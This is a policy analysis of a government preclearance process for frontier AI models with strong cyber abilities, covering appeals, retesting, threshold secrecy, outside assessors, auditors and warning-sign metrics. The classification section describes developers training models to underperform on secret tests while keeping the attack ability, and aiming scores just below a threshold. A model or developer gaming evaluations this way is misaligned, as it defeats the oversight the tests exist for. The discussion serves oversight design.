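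De Mooy would allow only five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This default gives the agency a strong reason to finish on time, but it also rewards a developer that is slow to provide a working copy, so time spent waiting for the copy should not count toward the deadline. An overworked agency might also let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. A short extension, with the reason recorded, seems better than an automatic release or an unlimited wait.

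### Challenging a designation

The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers will receive test results only "as appropriate", that the government has no deadline for responding to developers, and that they will have limited means to challenge a designation. Hickok adds that developers without security clearances might not learn how their own models scored. De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security, and letting them appeal to a different government authority. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts when the government restricts a model, and perhaps to have the power to overturn the restriction.

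The courts already offer some protection. Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to make preclearance mandatory, because the order cites no law permitting it. But that protection mostly helps a developer that refuses to take part. Wilson Sonsini considers a designated model a strong candidate for export controls, and the order's promise that participation is voluntary does not limit those controls. A mistaken designation could therefore harm a developer much more than a 30-day wait would.

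Many challenges would be about the tests. For example, Zero Energy's misconfigured router made AISI's range easier than intended, and a developer could fairly ask for new runs after such a fault. Complaints about bad luck need more care, because only developers whose models scored above the threshold will make them. The agency should therefore add any new runs to the old ones and discard earlier runs only when it finds a fault in the set-up. A second team should do the repeat tests.

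### Conditions, retesting and removal

Designation depends on what a model can do, while release conditions also depend on its safeguards. A covered model with strong safeguards may need few conditions. The developer of a model with weak filters might have to limit advanced cyber work to approved defenders, as OpenAI did with Astra. Each condition should have an end date or a test that would lift it. Otherwise, an old restriction can remain because nobody has reviewed it.

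The choice of trusted partners needs rules too. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access, with no published criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a model to one political party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other party's. There is no evidence of anything like this extreme case, but unpublished criteria would make it hard to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that the applicant maintains software that hospitals depend on and can distribute a patch within two weeks.

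After release, the developer should report any further training and any change that gives the model more tools or a much larger compute budget. Cosmetic changes, such as a new colour for the chat window, shouldn't trigger a retest. The model's name is a poor guide to whether it needs retesting, as the two versions of Mythos Preview showed. A sensible rule would be to do ten screening runs after each reported change, then full tests if the score rises noticeably. The agency should also retest covered models about every six months, even if developers change nothing.

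A model should leave the category when it no longer adds to the risk. This can happen in two ways:

- **The baseline has caught up.** Anyone can download a model that is at least as good at the skill that led to designation.
- **Defences have caught up.** The model no longer succeeds often enough against up-to-date replicas of the systems the threshold protects.

The agency should not remove a model's designation just because a stronger closed model has been released or because an open model has succeeded once, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones. When the agency compares a covered model with an open one, it should give both the same number of runs.

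Removal could happen in stages. If the baseline has caught up, restrictions on use should end first. Early access for defenders can continue a little longer if they are still finding new flaws, and the duty to report major updates should end last. The developer could request removal, but a small company may not have the staff to prepare a case, so the agency should also check all covered models whenever a strong open-weight model appears. Developers may replace most models before removal matters. Removal matters more for features still under restriction, and for customers who would otherwise switch to an open model of equal ability.

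### What to publish and what to classify

The order requires a classified benchmarking process. The White House also chose to withhold the voluntary framework, which the order does not require to be secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment. She quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

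Publishing the criteria would let companies plan and let outsiders check whether the threshold had moved and whether the agencies applied it consistently. GAO could criticise the supercomputer limits in detail partly because the numbers were public. Hickok notes that the order gives GAO no role in the new process and doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

Hickok also accepts the main argument for classification, that an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. The other concern is that developers could train to the test. They usually do this to raise a score, but here they have reason to lower it. A company that knew the exact tasks could leave similar examples out of its training data, producing a model that fails the tests but can still carry out slightly different attacks.

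These arguments apply mainly to the tasks. De Mooy cites export controls, where the government published limits on encryption strength and computing speed but kept its assessment methods classified. An attacker would learn very little from a published threshold such as "completes a 20-hour network attack in 30% of runs", but a developer could use it to stop at 28%.

Secrecy gives only partial protection against that, because developers learn from their own results. If a company's 8-hour model is below the threshold and its 20-hour model is above it, the threshold lies between 8 and 20 hours. If its next model, at 13 hours, is also covered, the range narrows to 8 to 13. A company that submits several models a year will soon know roughly where the threshold is, while a new competitor and the public will not. Publishing an approximate level would remove much of that advantage, and the agency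 could still keep the exact figure and the tasks secret.

Even if the agencies refuse to publish the level, they could disclose how the system is working. De Mooy asks for yearly unclassified figures on the number of models reviewed, how long reviews took and how they ended, along with prompt notice of any restriction. The agencies could add the number of models designated and removed, and the date and direction of each revision. Quarterly figures would be more useful because models improve quickly. De Mooy also proposes consequences for failing to report, such as a report to an inspector general and, after repeated failures, a requirement that Congress reauthorise the process.

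The government seems instead to have been moving toward publishing less. De Mooy says that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI and AISI later published their results for Kimi K3, so any ban was incomplete. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, so publishing its weaknesses doesn't embarrass any American developer.

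### Whether secrecy favours large companies

In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint that the largest developers know the rules while everyone else has to guess. Semafor, which first reported the letter, said the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings.

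The accounts of who attended don't quite agree. Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" came to the August meeting, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Both could be right if officials held a wider meeting and a narrower briefing on the same day. The smaller companies' attendance weakens the claim that only the largest companies have seen anything, but companies that weren't invited still can't read the document.

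It is harder to say who gains from the framework itself. A developer outside it avoids the wait, which could help companies trying to catch up. But customers may prefer models that seem to have government approval, and Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. De Mooy suggests encouraging participation by letting developers announce that their models completed the review. This would make the approval more valuable. It would also be unfair unless any developer could apply, regardless of its size or whether it publishes its weights.

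### The Federation's proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order's wording is ambiguous on this, but the NSA has a part in both tasks on either reading. In October 2026, the Federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. It named four candidates:

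- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

These centres would assess models, but officials with security clearances would make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

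Federally funded research and development centres do depend on the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that contractors run the centres but federal support sustains them, and that each must have a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists counts their existing ties to the agencies as an advantage. But for catching NSA mistakes, independence from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, matters more than independence from developers. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre at the Commerce Department instead. It would be further from the NSA, but the government would have to set it up and hire its staff first.

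The Federation concedes that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers both manageable. Whether they are depends on how the assessor works. If it repeated the agency's 15 days of testing afterwards, the review would take 45 days, longer than the order allows. If it watched the agency's tests and ran 20 more at the same time, it would need only three more copies of a range as slow as Zero Energy and would cause no delay. It could also check the threshold and the test protocol between reviews. This is probably the most valuable thing an outside assessor could do, because an error in either affects every model. Staffing is a more serious concern. The Software Engineering Institute is home to CERT/CC, which already lacked the money for enough vulnerability analysts, according to Katie Moussouris.

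### What the accord's auditors can check

The voluntary accord of 29 September also provides for outside auditors, but they have a different job. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the plan also includes oversight by company boards. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which Duball calls xAI and the White House calls SpaceX.

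CNA (2026) reports that the companies accepted several deadlines at the meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The order is slightly odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against.

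With enough access, an auditor could check whether the model a company released is the one it submitted, whether the company reported later updates, and whether only approved customers can use restricted features. The auditor could also look for models that the company uses internally without telling the government.

But an auditor of one company can't tell whether the NSA treats that company like its rivals, and an auditor without a security clearance can't see the threshold. Microsoft attended the August briefing but didn't sign the accord, so it has no auditor under the accord. The companies also choose their auditors and set their own minimum standards. So the auditors can help enforce the release conditions, but they can't replace an outside check on the threshold.

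### Warning signs

An agency should decide in advance what would make it reconsider the threshold. The triggers below are examples, and each should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic change.

| Warning sign | Illustrative trigger | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier releases covered | Above 80% over six months | Designation no longer helps reviewers choose between releases |
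| Share of reviews that changed anything | Below 10% over a year | Reviews delay models without making anyone safer |
| Time since the last revision, or a published decision to keep the threshold | More than 6 months | Nobody is maintaining the threshold |
| Median time from handover to decision | More than 30 days | Reviewers have too many models |
| Models just below the threshold | At least 8 of the last 10 models close to it | Developers are aiming below it, or the tests miss some ability |

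To calculate the share of frontier releases covered, the agency needs to define "frontier release" in a way that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the main models of every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A high share is worrying if few of the reviews are useful, but it is not a failure in itself.

A review changes something if it leads to a repaired flaw, a stronger safeguard, a new condition or a delay. The 10% trigger is close to the share of supercomputer notices that led to a demand for a licence in the late 1990s. A low share of reviews that change something can be misleading, since developers who know what reviewers will look for may fix problems before submitting a model. A low share can also occur by chance. If each review has a 10% chance of changing something, 12 reviews in a row will change nothing about 28% of the time (0.9^12).

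Waiting time should include any queue before testing starts, or the agency could meet its target by accepting models late. The agency should also record how much of the wait the developer caused.

The agency can compare the number of models in a band just below the threshold with the number in an equally wide band just above it. If a model near the threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, eight or more of ten would fall below only about 5% of the time. Because there are few frontier developers, ten such models may take more than a year to appear, and the agency would have to recalculate earlier scores if the threshold moved. A single model that does well on the public screening test but unexpectedly badly on the classified one deserves a closer look before then.

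Outsiders could track most of these signs from quarterly figures. But they can't count the models just below a secret threshold, so the agency should give that count to an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances.
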